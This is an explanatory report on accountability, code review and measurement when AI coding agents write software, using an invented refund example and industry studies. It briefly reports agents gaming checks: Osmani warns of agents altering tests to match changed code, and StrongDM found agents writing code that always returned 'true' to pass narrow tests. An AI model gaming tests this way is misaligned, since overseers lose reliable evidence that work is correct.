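# Speed, correctness and accountability when AI agents build software

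## How AI agents build software, and what accountability means there

An AI coding agent carries out a software task in several steps, using tools such as a code editor, a command line or a cloud account. A person describes what they want, and the agent reads the existing code, changes it, runs the tests and submits the result. Earlier coding assistants mostly suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed. An agent can work for hours on its own, and one engineer can run several at once.

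Some large technology companies report that AI now writes most of their new code. Anthropic stated in its stock-market prospectus that its AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Both companies sell coding agents and reported these figures themselves. Anthropic's prospectus does not define a contribution, which could be a single line or a whole set of changes, and the company concedes that no third party has verified several of its internal metrics.

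Percentages like these only cover who wrote the code, not who checked that it does what people wanted or who has to explain the failure when it doesn't.

### One change, from request to live system

In an invented example, a team of ten engineers runs a payments service that moves money from shoppers to online shops and sends it back when a shop grants a refund. Some refunds fail at the first attempt because a bank's system is down or its reply never arrives, and the service has to try again. The team wants the retry code rewritten and gives the job to an agent.

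*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) divides the path from a request to the live system into nine steps: task assignment, plan, writing, pull request, automatic checks, review, approval, merge and deployment. Farrag and Saber read what the makers of four agents (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) publish about each step. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers documentation, so a given team may work quite differently.

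A product manager or senior engineer used to describe a problem in a ticket and give it to a colleague, who could ask what they meant. Now anyone with permission to change the code can assign the ticket to Copilot's agent, and teams can set up automations that start an agent when an event occurs. On the invented team, an engineer writes one sentence: "Retry failed refunds automatically, so that customers stop calling support."

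The colleague would then have planned the work, either in their head or, for a big change, in a design note that others read. Agents also produce plans. Cursor and Claude Code have a planning mode that blocks all edits until a person approves the plan, but the user has to switch to that mode first. People can inspect Copilot's plan, but Copilot doesn't wait for them to do so.

Writing code used to be the slow part of building software, but an agent can do it in minutes. It edits the files, adds tests and opens a pull request, a proposed code change that goes through checks and review before the team accepts it. An engineer who opened a pull request could explain why they had chosen one approach over another. Agents also reason, often visibly, but the software engineer Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that teams usually discard this reasoning once the code exists, so reviewers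 have to reconstruct the purpose of the change.

The change then goes through automatic checks, such as tests and code scanners, which run without a person. These checks existed before agents, but now one agent may write both the code and its tests, and some agents, such as Claude Code, can respond to a failed check by themselves. GitHub is stricter by default and starts the checks on Copilot's pull requests only after a person with write access clicks a button, ideally after reading the code. Farrag and Saber note that the button works even if the person hasn't read it.

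In code review, a colleague read the change and left comments. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as a largely manual process, but at Anthropic it no longer is. Automated review, in which an AI system comments on a pull request or gives a verdict, covers nearly every pull request there, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026). Claude has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before a human looks at them, according to members of the Claude Code team whom Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog in October. However, the product's findings neither approve nor block a change, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Code Review*.

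A second engineer approved the change, and one of the two then merged it into the shared code. The four tools differ most in how they handle these steps. Copilot's agent can neither approve nor merge its own pull request, and the person who gave it the task cannot approve it either. (GitHub describes a separate feature that merges on a user's instruction once the platform's rules allow it.) Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. This mode blocks the merging of any change that no human has approved, unless a person overrides the block. Cursor offers a product that approves pull requests itself if their risk is below a limit set by the customer. With that product switched on, the last human judgement about a low-risk change may be the choice of that limit, perhaps months earlier.

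Deployment puts merged code into the live system that users depend on. A release engineer used to do this, or a script did it after every merge. Devin's hosting feature requires a person's explicit approval for each deployment. Claude Code's auto mode blocks deployments to the live system by default. On GitHub, a team can choose to require approval from people it names before deployment.

In the invented example, the refund change goes through all nine steps in an afternoon. Every test passes. An automated reviewer suggests a clearer variable name, and the agent adopts it. A colleague with many other reviews waiting approves and merges the change, and the service is running it by evening. Over the following week, some customers receive their refund twice.

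### Why passing the tests is not enough

Software is correct when it does what the people who asked for it intended, including in situations that nobody mentioned. A test sets up only one situation, runs the code and compares the result with the one somebody expected. Passing a thousand tests shows only that the program behaved as expected in those thousand situations, under the conditions that the tests created.

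In the invented case, the old code gave every attempt at a given refund the same reference number, so that the bank could recognise a repeat and pay only once. The agent's version creates a new number for each attempt. This does no harm when the bank has refused the refund, or when it has paid and the service has received its confirmation. But if the bank pays and the confirmation gets lost, the service treats the refund as failed and tries again under a new number, so the bank pays again.

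The agent's tests use a stand-in for the bank that always replies. Suppose the service makes up to five attempts and stops at the first confirmation. If every attempt ends in either a refusal or a confirmed payment, there are six possible histories (a confirmation on one of the five attempts, or none at all), and the tests can cover them all. If a payment can also go through but have its confirmation lost, there are 63 histories, and the customer is paid at least twice in 52 of them. Lost replies are rare, so only some customers get the extra money. But no number of further tests with the same stand-in would have found the fault.

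Tests can also miss a requirement that nobody wrote down. Everybody in the invented team knew that a customer must not receive the same refund twice, so nobody had recorded it. Osmani doesn't expect automated review to solve this problem soon, since a model reviews the code that exists and rarely flags a requirement that nobody thought to state. He also warns of agents that change what the code does and then alter the test to match. He writes that if a team ships a payments system whenever its tests pass, the system will keep causing incidents while the tests still pass.

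A human engineer could have made the same mistake with the reference numbers, but one who had worked on the service for years would probably have known what they were for or whom to ask.

### What it means to answer for a change

The shops have lost money, and they want to know what happened. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public-administration scholar Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. He was writing about the European Union, but the definition also fits a software team easily. In the invented team, the actor is the engineer who approved the refund change. The forum is the head of engineering, who asks her what she checked and can take away her right to approve payment code.

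This is narrower than the everyday sense of the word, in which calling people "accountable" often praises them for taking their duties seriously. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes that sense, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism, and only the mechanism gives the shops someone to question.

Bovens argues that accountability requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor merely supplies information. These consequences can be informal or pleasant. A complete log of an agent's actions is therefore not accountability, because no particular person has to read it or answer questions about it. A rule that stops an agent from deploying isn't accountability either, because it exercises control in advance, whereas an account comes afterwards. Control and accountability are connected, though, since actors who expect a bad judgement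 tend to adjust what they do beforehand. For example, an engineer who knows she will have to explain an approval has a reason to read the change first.

Accountability is different from causing the harm, being to blame for it, or having to pay for it. The agent's code, a vague request, a stand-in bank that always replied, and an approval together caused the double refunds. Blame is narrower than cause, because it requires that a person knew or should have known about the danger and could have done something about it. The engineer who approved may have a good answer on both points. If so, the head of engineering can hear her account and find no fault, but she was still accountable. Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, would probably fall on the company that runs the service, not on the engineer. A system can cause harm when nobody had the knowledge and control that blame requires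 (a responsibility gap), or the blame can fall on a human operator who barely controlled it (a moral crumple zone, in Elish's term).

The agent itself is a poor fit for the role of actor. Osmani makes the practical point that nobody can page a model at three in the morning. The agent will produce an explanation if someone asks, but the forum has few ways to impose consequences on it. The team can restrict or replace the agent, but that is control rather than accountability, and the agent has no job or professional reputation to lose.

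An organisation can be an actor in Bovens's sense, and the company must answer to its shops. But it may still be unclear who inside the company contributed what. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands, and agents add more contributors. A team therefore also needs a named human who is accountable for each decision. That person must explain the decision, face others' judgement of it, and bear the consequences.

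### Why speed puts pressure on the checks

As Osmani describes, code review used to keep up without anyone planning for it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent now produces a thousand lines in far less time than a person needs to read them. Each check therefore holds up more finished work than it used to, and people who want speed are tempted to shorten the checks or skip them. Doing so saves time immediately but later leads to faults and to decisions that nobody can explain, which somebody else often has to deal with.

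Suppose the invented team has 30 hours a week for review and each review takes 30 minutes, so it can review 60 pull requests a week. Before agents, its engineers opened 50 a week, which took 25 hours to review. With agents they open 100, which would take 50 hours, 20 more than the team has. Without anyone deciding to lower the standard, the team can end up leaving 40 pull requests a week in a growing queue, merging them unread, or reviewing all 100 in 18 minutes each.

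Real firms also seem to run short of capacity to review code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but the gain did not fully carry over to the firms' software output, because reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, reports that developers on her own team at Google faced a constant stream of small approval requests and began to click "Approve" by reflex.

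The tradeoff doesn't always hold, because a better check can both save time and prevent faults. In the invented team, a single test in which the bank pays but its reply gets lost would have stopped the refund change within seconds, without using any of the 30 hours. Automated review may help in the same way. Anthropic reports that after it introduced automated review, the share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. People still decided what to approve.

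Pichai has claimed an improvement in both speed and correctness at Google. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports him saying that in the four weeks after Google launched Argon, its newest AI for coding, engineers submitted 30% more changes and rollbacks, which reverse changes already submitted, fell by a third. If he meant the number of rollbacks rather than the share of changes reversed, that share fell by almost half. Either would be a large gain, but four weeks is a short time, the figures are Google's own, and they don't isolate the effect of Argon from whatever else changed. Rollback figures also leave out faults that nobody has noticed yet, so the invented refund change would have counted as a success for its first few days.

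## Measuring whether speed is costing correctness

Other measures of software work also miss things, but not the same things as rollback figures, so a team has to track several to find out how much correctness it is losing to speed. It also needs to know what those measures were before it started using agents.

### What the common measures count

The best-known definitions of throughput and instability come from *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) by DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that has studied for more than a decade how teams deliver software. DORA measures throughput by the time a change takes to get from a developer's commit (saving it to the code's shared history) to the live system, the number of deployments in a given period, and the time a team needs to recover from a failed deployment. It measures instability by the change failure rate, which is the share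 of deployments that need immediate repair, and by the share of deployments that were unplanned and made only because of an incident.

DORA's five measures don't include merged pull requests per engineer, which some companies set as their target. They also don't show whether a person looked at a change. The table lists seven measures a team can track and applies each to the invented refund change.

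| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out | The invented refund change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | Merged pull requests per engineer per month | Whether the changes work or were worth making | Adds one, and its repair adds another |
| Time from first commit to release | Hours until a change reaches the live system | Whether anyone spent those hours checking | One afternoon, which looks excellent |
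| Change failure rate | Share of deployments that cause a fault needing a fix or a reversal | Faults that nobody has traced to a deployment | A success for about a week |
| Reverts | Changes that undo an earlier one | Faults that the team repairs with new code | None, if the team patches the retry code |
| Follow-up fixes | Bug fixes to the same code soon afterwards | Late repairs, and which change caused the fault | One, after a week |
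| Defects found by users | Faults that customers or shops report | Faults that users overlook or don't mind | Few reports from customers, who gained money |
| Changes with a human comment | Share of pull requests on which a person wrote something | Careful reading that ends in silence | Falls on the day of the merge |

On the evening of the merge, most of these figures looked fine or had not moved. Only the share of changes with a human comment had worsened, because the colleague approved the change without commenting.

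A comment is still only a rough sign that someone checked the code. A reviewer can read every line and have nothing to add, or write "nice" without reading. The comment may also come from an AI system. Much of the rise in substantive comments at Anthropic, for example, presumably came from its automated reviewer. If a team counts comments by people and AI systems together, the share of changes with comments could rise while its people read less.

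### What a target does to the count

Suppose the head of engineering in the invented team asks for twice as many merged pull requests by next summer. Her engineers can get there by building more, as she intends, but they can also split one change into three, pick small chores over hard problems, or approve a colleague's work quickly and hope for the same in return. Mistakes also raise the count. The refund change counted as one pull request, its repair will be another, and a script to find the customers who received two refunds will be a third, so a fault that cost the shops money will add as much to the count as three good changes.

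This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. As long as nobody gained from a higher count, the head of engineering could learn something about the work from a rise. Once she rewards the count, she can no longer tell how much of a rise comes from the work and how much from the reward.

Managers also treat their engineers' AI use as a target. In a 2026 survey by Atlassian, which makes tools for software teams, 60% of developers reported that their organisation reads AI use as a sign of productivity. According to IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian*, 41% admitted that they sometimes use AI more than they need to because they feel that others expect it. Atlassian cautions that these are the perceptions of 1,155 developers, but perceptions are good evidence of whether people feel pressure. Managers similarly often use DORA's measures to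 benchmark teams, according to the analyst firm RedMonk, although DORA's researchers have always objected to this.

### A company that set out to double its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used AI tools, when and how heavily. The anonymous company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

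The company was an unusually favorable setting for AI because it put no limit on spending for the tools and many of its code repositories were new. He and colleagues therefore regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

The raw count of pull requests did double, from an average of 21.2 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the email.

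It is harder to say how much of this came from AI. Developers who took up the tools early had been opening far more pull requests than their colleagues even before that, so comparing users with non-users would credit the tools with that earlier difference. He and colleagues instead compared each developer with their own past. To allow for things that affected everybody, such as a busy season or the email itself, they also looked at colleagues whose use of AI did not change in the same months.

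Suppose a developer opened 20 pull requests a month before she started using AI and 30 afterwards, a rise of 50%. Over the same months, colleagues whose AI use stayed the same went from 20 to 24, a rise of 20%. Whatever caused their increase probably affected her too. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so the estimated effect of AI is 25% rather than 50%. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design because it subtracts one change from another, which on a logarithmic scale is equivalent to dividing. The design is "staggered" when people start at different times, as they did in this company.

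The method assumes that, without AI, the developer's count would have changed in the same way as her colleagues' counts. The company's data support this assumption, since developers' counts were flat in the months before they started using AI and rose only afterwards. But if the most enthusiastic developers started using AI and working harder in the same month, the estimate of AI's effect would include the effect of working harder.

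In the model that He and colleagues prefer, a developer's monthly count of pull requests rises by about 12% when they start using AI, then keeps rising as they accumulate AI-written code. At the levels of use in April 2026, these two effects add up to 0.38 on the model's logarithmic scale, or 46% more pull requests per developer (e^0.38 ≈ 1.46). This cautious estimate is less than half of the raw increase of 109%. The rest comes from a company-wide trend, whatever its cause.

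Some estimates are lower. If the effect of adoption is modeled as a single step instead of one that grows, the estimated gain is about 42% in the baseline model and about 22% in a stricter version that compares developers only within the same month. Two other methods, which compare each new user only with people who have not yet started, give about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these two methods understate an effect that grows with use, because they count the steep rise of early 2026 as an effect of the time period rather than of adoption. That may well be right, but the size of the gain is still much less certain than its direction.

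He and colleagues looked for signs that developers had gamed the target and found few. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, whereas splitting work up would have made pull requests smaller. Developers were active on only about one more day a month. New features grew 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

Bug fixes may have increased because developers finally had time to fix old faults, or because the new code introduced more faults. He et al. could not tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker, yet this distinction matters most for judging whether speed reduced correctness.

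### Who checked the extra changes

The company as a whole handled 3.1 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, partly because it had more active developers. It had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

Automated review filled most of the gap, with its coverage rising from about 19% of pull requests to about 84%. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on about 21%, down from about 39%. Silent approvals stayed at about half of all pull requests. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This pattern fits Boonstra's account of colleagues who clicked "Approve" by reflex, though a silent approval can also follow careful reading.

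These percentages don't show how much the total grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. Applying the percentages to those totals gives about 11 of the earlier 100 that were merged without human review, compared with about 99 of the later 310. The number with a human comment rose from about 39 to about 65, so people were not checking less than before. But the number without one rose from about 61 to about 245.

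A fall in overall waiting times at the company could easily have misled a manager into thinking that human review had recovered. As volume outgrew the reviewers in 2025, the slowest pull requests took longer and longer, until one in ten needed more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. That figure came down in early 2026 because the company sent a smaller share of its changes through human review. Among the pull requests that received a human comment, one in ten still took more than about 73 hours, compared with about 63 before the rise.

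A team that tracks only speed would have recorded the doubled count and falling delay as successes, while people were commenting on a much smaller share of the code.

### Why steady reverts do not settle the matter

The share of the company's pull requests that revert an earlier one fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if lighter review had let many more faults through. In the week or two after an AI-written change was merged, its author opened more bug fixes than usual, but also more new features, to about the same extent. He et al. rightly take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out some loss of quality.

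Reverts, like rollbacks at Google, don't capture faults that nobody has noticed yet, and a fault in a rarely used part of a system can go unnoticed for a year. The data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of the company's pull requests, and there had been little time for faults in much of that code to appear.

Developers can also fix a fault without reverting the change that caused it. An agent can write a fix in minutes, so a team that used to revert bad changes may now patch them instead. Its revert rate would then fall even if it had as many faults as before.

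When a team merges more pull requests and reverts the same share of them, the number of reverts rises. If the invented team reverts 2% of its pull requests, that is one a week when it merges 50 and two a week when it merges 100, so its customers experience twice as many faults. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8. The revert rate per pull request improved, but people who depend on the software have more failures to deal with.

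Finally, some problems never lead to a revert. He et al. had no data on incidents, user-reported defects, or how hard the code had become to maintain, so a change that worked but that nobody on the team understood would have looked like a good one.

### Comparisons across agents, projects and firms

Public code repositories also let researchers compare changes by agents with changes by people in the same projects. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and followed the merged pull requests for 90 days. Five commercial agents opened 33,596 of the 37,623, and humans opened the rest.

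Projects reverted 11.5% of human changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin. The paper compares the odds of a revert, which are the number of changes reverted divided by the number kept. The odds for Codex were half those for humans (an odds ratio of 0.50), and the odds for Devin were 31% higher than for humans (1.31). The revert rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ measurably from the human rate.

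These figures are a poor basis for choosing an agent. People decide which agent gets which task, so Codex may have received easier ones, and all five products have changed since July 2025. Kraishan also identified reverts from the messages attached to later changes in the file that a pull request had altered most. This method misses faults that developers fixed without saying so, and it may count the revert of somebody else's change to the same file. The finding that revert rates differ between agents does carry over to other teams, so a team with two agents should track each agent's rate separately.

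Kraishan's paper also shows how dividing by size can mislead. Claude Code's changes had by far the least follow-up work per changed line, with a median of 0.5 later commits per 100 lines, against 5.3 for human changes. But its median pull request changed 495 lines, while the median human one changed 52, and the number of later commits per pull request hardly differed. Nearly all of the apparent advantage comes from the size of the changes, and large changes are harder to review.

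Reverts would not reveal code that works but is getting more complicated. An earlier study by He and other colleagues, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2026), used the same staggered design on open-source projects that adopted Cursor. Speed rose in the short term and code complexity rose in the long term, which He and colleagues describe as a persistent tradeoff between velocity and quality. Complex code is harder to change safely, so months later it may slow work or lead to faults in changes that seem unrelated.

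Coding activity can grow much faster than the amount of software that people can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The slower reviews that Chen and Stratton found may explain part of the gap.

Averages can overstate the growth in output for most teams. CircleCI (2026), which runs automatic checks for software companies, reported that the average number of daily runs per project grew by 59% in a year, but by 4% for the median team. The busiest 5% of teams nearly doubled their runs, which pulled up the average. Runs are also a poor measure of output, because an agent that fails a test and tries again has produced two runs.

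### DORA on stability and METR on speed

DORA's findings are less reassuring than the steady reverts. Its 2024 data linked more use of AI to lower throughput and lower stability. Its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, conducted in June and July, linked more use of AI to higher throughput but still to lower stability. Google Cloud says faster development exposes weaknesses later in the process, so a larger volume of changes leads to more instability when teams lack strong automated testing and quick feedback. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput improved before stability.

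These results don't necessarily contradict those of He and colleagues. DORA surveyed people about deployments that went wrong, whereas He and colleagues counted changes that undid other changes, in one company with unusually good conditions. DORA's estimates are also on a standardised scale that can't be converted into a number of extra failures. Circei, who heads a company that sells engineering metrics, reports in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (2026) that DORA is not running its annual survey in 2026, so the 2025 findings will remain the latest of their kind for a while.

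Sceptics of AI coding tools often cite a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The trial was careful, but it measured the tools of the time, and METR no longer presents the result as describing the current situation.

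METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks done with AI took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new developers, they took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR believes the true time savings are probably larger than these estimates.

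Developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made its effect hard to measure. Some declined to take part for that reason, and lower pay probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. All this tends to remove the people and tasks that AI helps most, and METR calls its own estimate a bad proxy for the real effect.

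METR's trial measured time, not faults, so it provides little direct evidence about correctness, though some developers mentioned that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions. The trial does show how quickly the chance to make a clean comparison disappears. A company that waits a year to measure how its engineers work without agents may find none willing to do so.

### Why surveys of outages are weak evidence

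In a survey for Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, 81% of engineering leaders said AI coding tools had been linked to an incident or outage at their organisation within six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). An independent research firm, Coleman Parkes, conducted the survey (InfoQ, 2026, *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates*).

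The company Undo benefits if readers conclude that AI-written code needs more debugging. That alone wouldn't make the survey answers false, and the 300 respondents have relevant experience, since they work at large American and British companies with complex, mission-critical systems where faults are expensive. But this also means they don't represent software teams in general. They were also giving their impressions of what had caused an incident, which is often hard to establish even with full records.

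The bigger problem is that whether a company had at least one incident depends mostly on how many changes it makes. Suppose each AI-written change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an incident, and a company ships 2,000 of them in six months. The chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. Halving the failure rate would still leave it at about 63%. If people wrote all the changes with the original failure rate, it would again be 86%. Without the number of changes and a comparison with human work, we can't tell whether 81% is alarming or normal.

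Data collected automatically from companies' systems avoid the problem of memory but not the other problems. *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, by Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and bugs per developer by 54% in data on 22,000 developers. Incidents per pull request is a much better measure than Undo's. But the percentage increase doesn't show how common incidents are. A rise from 1 to 3.4 incidents per 10,000 changes would fit the figure as well as a rise from 1 to 3.4 per 100. Faros's customers are also not a random sample of companies, and its business depends on their wanting to measure such things. Its findings and DORA's are a reason for teams to look at their own incidents, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how many to expect.

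### How a team would notice the cost

Measures of code review change first. Within weeks of introducing agents, a team can see whether pull requests are getting larger, whether they wait longer for a first human reader, and whether the share with a human comment is falling. Reverts and follow-up fixes come later, because somebody has to find the faults first. Defects reported by users can take months to appear, and problems caused by tangled code can take even longer.

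Rare events take a long time to count, which gives small teams another reason to watch the early measures. Suppose the invented team's revert rate rises from 2% to 3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the team needs about 3,800 pull requests from before the change and as many from after it. At 50 a week before agents and 100 a week since, that means about a year and a half of old records and nearly nine months of new ones. If its comment share falls from 39% to 21%, as it did at He and colleagues' company, about 100 pull requests on each side are enough, so the team would know within a week.

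A falling comment share is a warning, not proof of a problem. The team may have reasonably decided that spelling corrections don't need comments. But if the share falls for code that moves money, and nobody decided that it should, the team has found a problem before its customers have. The team should not make the comment share a target, because reviewers would start writing "looks good" on everything to raise it.

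According to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), DORA's 2026 report on the return on AI investment describes an early dip in productivity as normal while people learn the tools, spend longer checking AI-written code, and wait for testing and approval to catch up. A team that judges its agents after six weeks may be measuring only this dip. If it judges them by throughput after a year, as the company with the doubling target might have, it may miss how code review changed.

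Either judgement needs a baseline, and the time to record one is before the agents arrive. He and colleagues used four months, which also helps to smooth out holidays and deadlines. The record should include:

- Every measure in the table above, as a number and as a share, for each repository separately. In He and colleagues' study, adopting AI raised a developer's count by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which could have been chance.
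- Reviews and comments by people, kept apart from those by programs. Bots accounted for about 38% of the review records at that company, and review bots for about half of the comments.
- A label on each pull request for the agent that wrote it, if any. About a third of the developers whom the company's tool logs showed as never having used AI had in fact opened at least one pull request with an AI label.
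- For each incident, the change that caused it and the day that change went live, in addition to the day somebody noticed.
- The hours that people spend on review.

The date a faulty change went live matters because recent code has had less time to fail, which makes it look better than old code. A fair comparison gives both the same amount of time, for example by counting the faults found within 90 days of each merge. Code merged in the last 90 days can't be compared this way yet, so its entry should be left blank.

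The invented team can also look for faults instead of waiting for them. Each month, an engineer could draw 20 merged pull requests at random and review them very carefully. If one change in twenty has a serious fault that a careful reader would find, the sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one. Doing this for a few months before the team starts using agents and a few months after gives an estimate of how the fault rate changed that doesn't depend on customers complaining or engineers reverting changes.

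A team that already works with agents can still recover much of the baseline, because code repositories usually keep old pull requests, approvals and comments. The team cannot recover hours that nobody recorded or the causes of incidents that nobody traced at the time.

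## Deciding how fast to go and which changes a person must review

A team that has its baseline can work out how much of the agents' speed it can use. Writing code is only part of delivering a change. Suppose it takes 30% of the invented team's delivery time, and agents do it five times as fast. The 30% shrinks to 6% and the other 70% stays the same, so delivery takes 76% of the time it used to, which makes it 1.32 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.76). By the same calculation, which programmers know as Amdahl's law, even agents that wrote code instantly would make delivery only 1.43 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.70).

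The calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the other steps take no longer than before. Review does take longer when more changes arrive.

### How many changes the reviewers can take

The invented team's 30 hours allow 60 reviews a week, but waits get long well before arrivals reach that number, because changes arrive unevenly and reviewers can't spend a quiet morning on changes that arrive in the afternoon. In the simplest queueing model, the average time a change spends in review, including the wait, is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals). At 50 arrivals a week, that is a tenth of a week, or half a working day. At 57, which is 14% more work, it is a third of a week, more than three times as long. At 59 it is a whole week, and from 60 on it grows without limit.

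The model assumes that changes arrive independently at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times vary at random, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, and that the team works through one queue in order, like a single reviewer who finishes 60 a week on average. The predicted waits are rough because real teams depart from all of these assumptions. For example, agents often deliver changes in bursts, which makes waits longer, while reviews of nearly equal length would make them shorter. The limit of 60 reviews a week is firmer, because reordering the queue doesn't give the team more hours to review.

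Reviewers reach the limit sooner when they send changes back for revision, and the share sent back grew at the firms that Chen and Stratton followed. If one change in five needs a second full review, 50 new changes a week require 60 reviews.

If the team reviews 60 of the 100 changes it receives each week and lets the rest pile up, 400 changes will be waiting after ten weeks, which is nearly seven weeks of review work.

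The team could spend more hours on review instead of letting changes queue, rushing reviews or skipping them. To bring average turnaround back to a tenth of a week with 100 changes arriving each week, it would need capacity for 110 reviews, or 55 hours. For ten engineers, that means five and a half hours each instead of three, which isn't unreasonable. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company this summer, and the median respondent reported 6 to 10 hours of review a week. They invited people who had recently commented on a change, so their sample leans towards active reviewers.

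Those hours weren't enough at that company either. Of those surveyed, 56% said keeping up had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Developers who used AI for their reviews reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to it.

Finally, the team can slow down its agents. If it accepts at most 54 changes a week, the average time in review is a sixth of a week, a little under one working day. This gives up less output than it seems to, because code waiting in a queue isn't useful to anyone yet and gets harder to merge as the code around it changes.

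### The dispute over reviewing every change

Some developers would rather remove the limit by dropping human review. At StrongDM, a security infrastructure company, the AI team's rules forbid people to write code and state that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". McCarthy (2026), the company's chief technology officer, explains why in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. He argues that since late 2024 AI models have tended to get closer to a correct program over a long task, whereas earlier models accumulated errors until the program collapsed.

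His team found that ordinary tests were not enough. Agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true" because that was enough to pass a narrow test. So the team wrote what it calls scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. An AI model estimates what fraction of all the runs would satisfy a user. The team also built working copies of six outside services, including Slack and Google Docs, to run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. According to StrongDM, people focus on specifying what they want and correcting the system as a whole.

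This method could have caught the invented refund fault only if somebody had thought to make the copy of the bank lose replies, and a team that thinks of that can add the test to an ordinary pipeline too. Willison, who had seen a demonstration by the team, asked in his post about it how the rule could be sensible when models are so prone to mistakes that no human would make. McCarthy publishes no defect figures that would answer him. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises a legal objection, arguing that dropping review inverts the way we assign responsibility for what software does and that existing regulation isn't prepared for this.

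*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a milder version at OpenAI, where a team of three engineers, later seven, built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. They merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. People may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents do nearly all of the reviewing. Lopopolo reasons that human attention is the scarce resource, so corrections take little effort and waiting causes long delays. According to Tessl, a vendor of AI coding tools, the team learned to trust the quality of the code out of necessity, when a third engineer joined and pull requests came in faster than the team could review them.

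At half an hour each, reviewing 3.5 pull requests would have taken an engineer an hour and three quarters a day, which is a lot but possible. However, the product grew to about a million lines, or nearly 700 per pull request, so careful review might have taken far longer. The engineers also lost some of the time they had saved, because for a while they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code, until they set agents to do that too.

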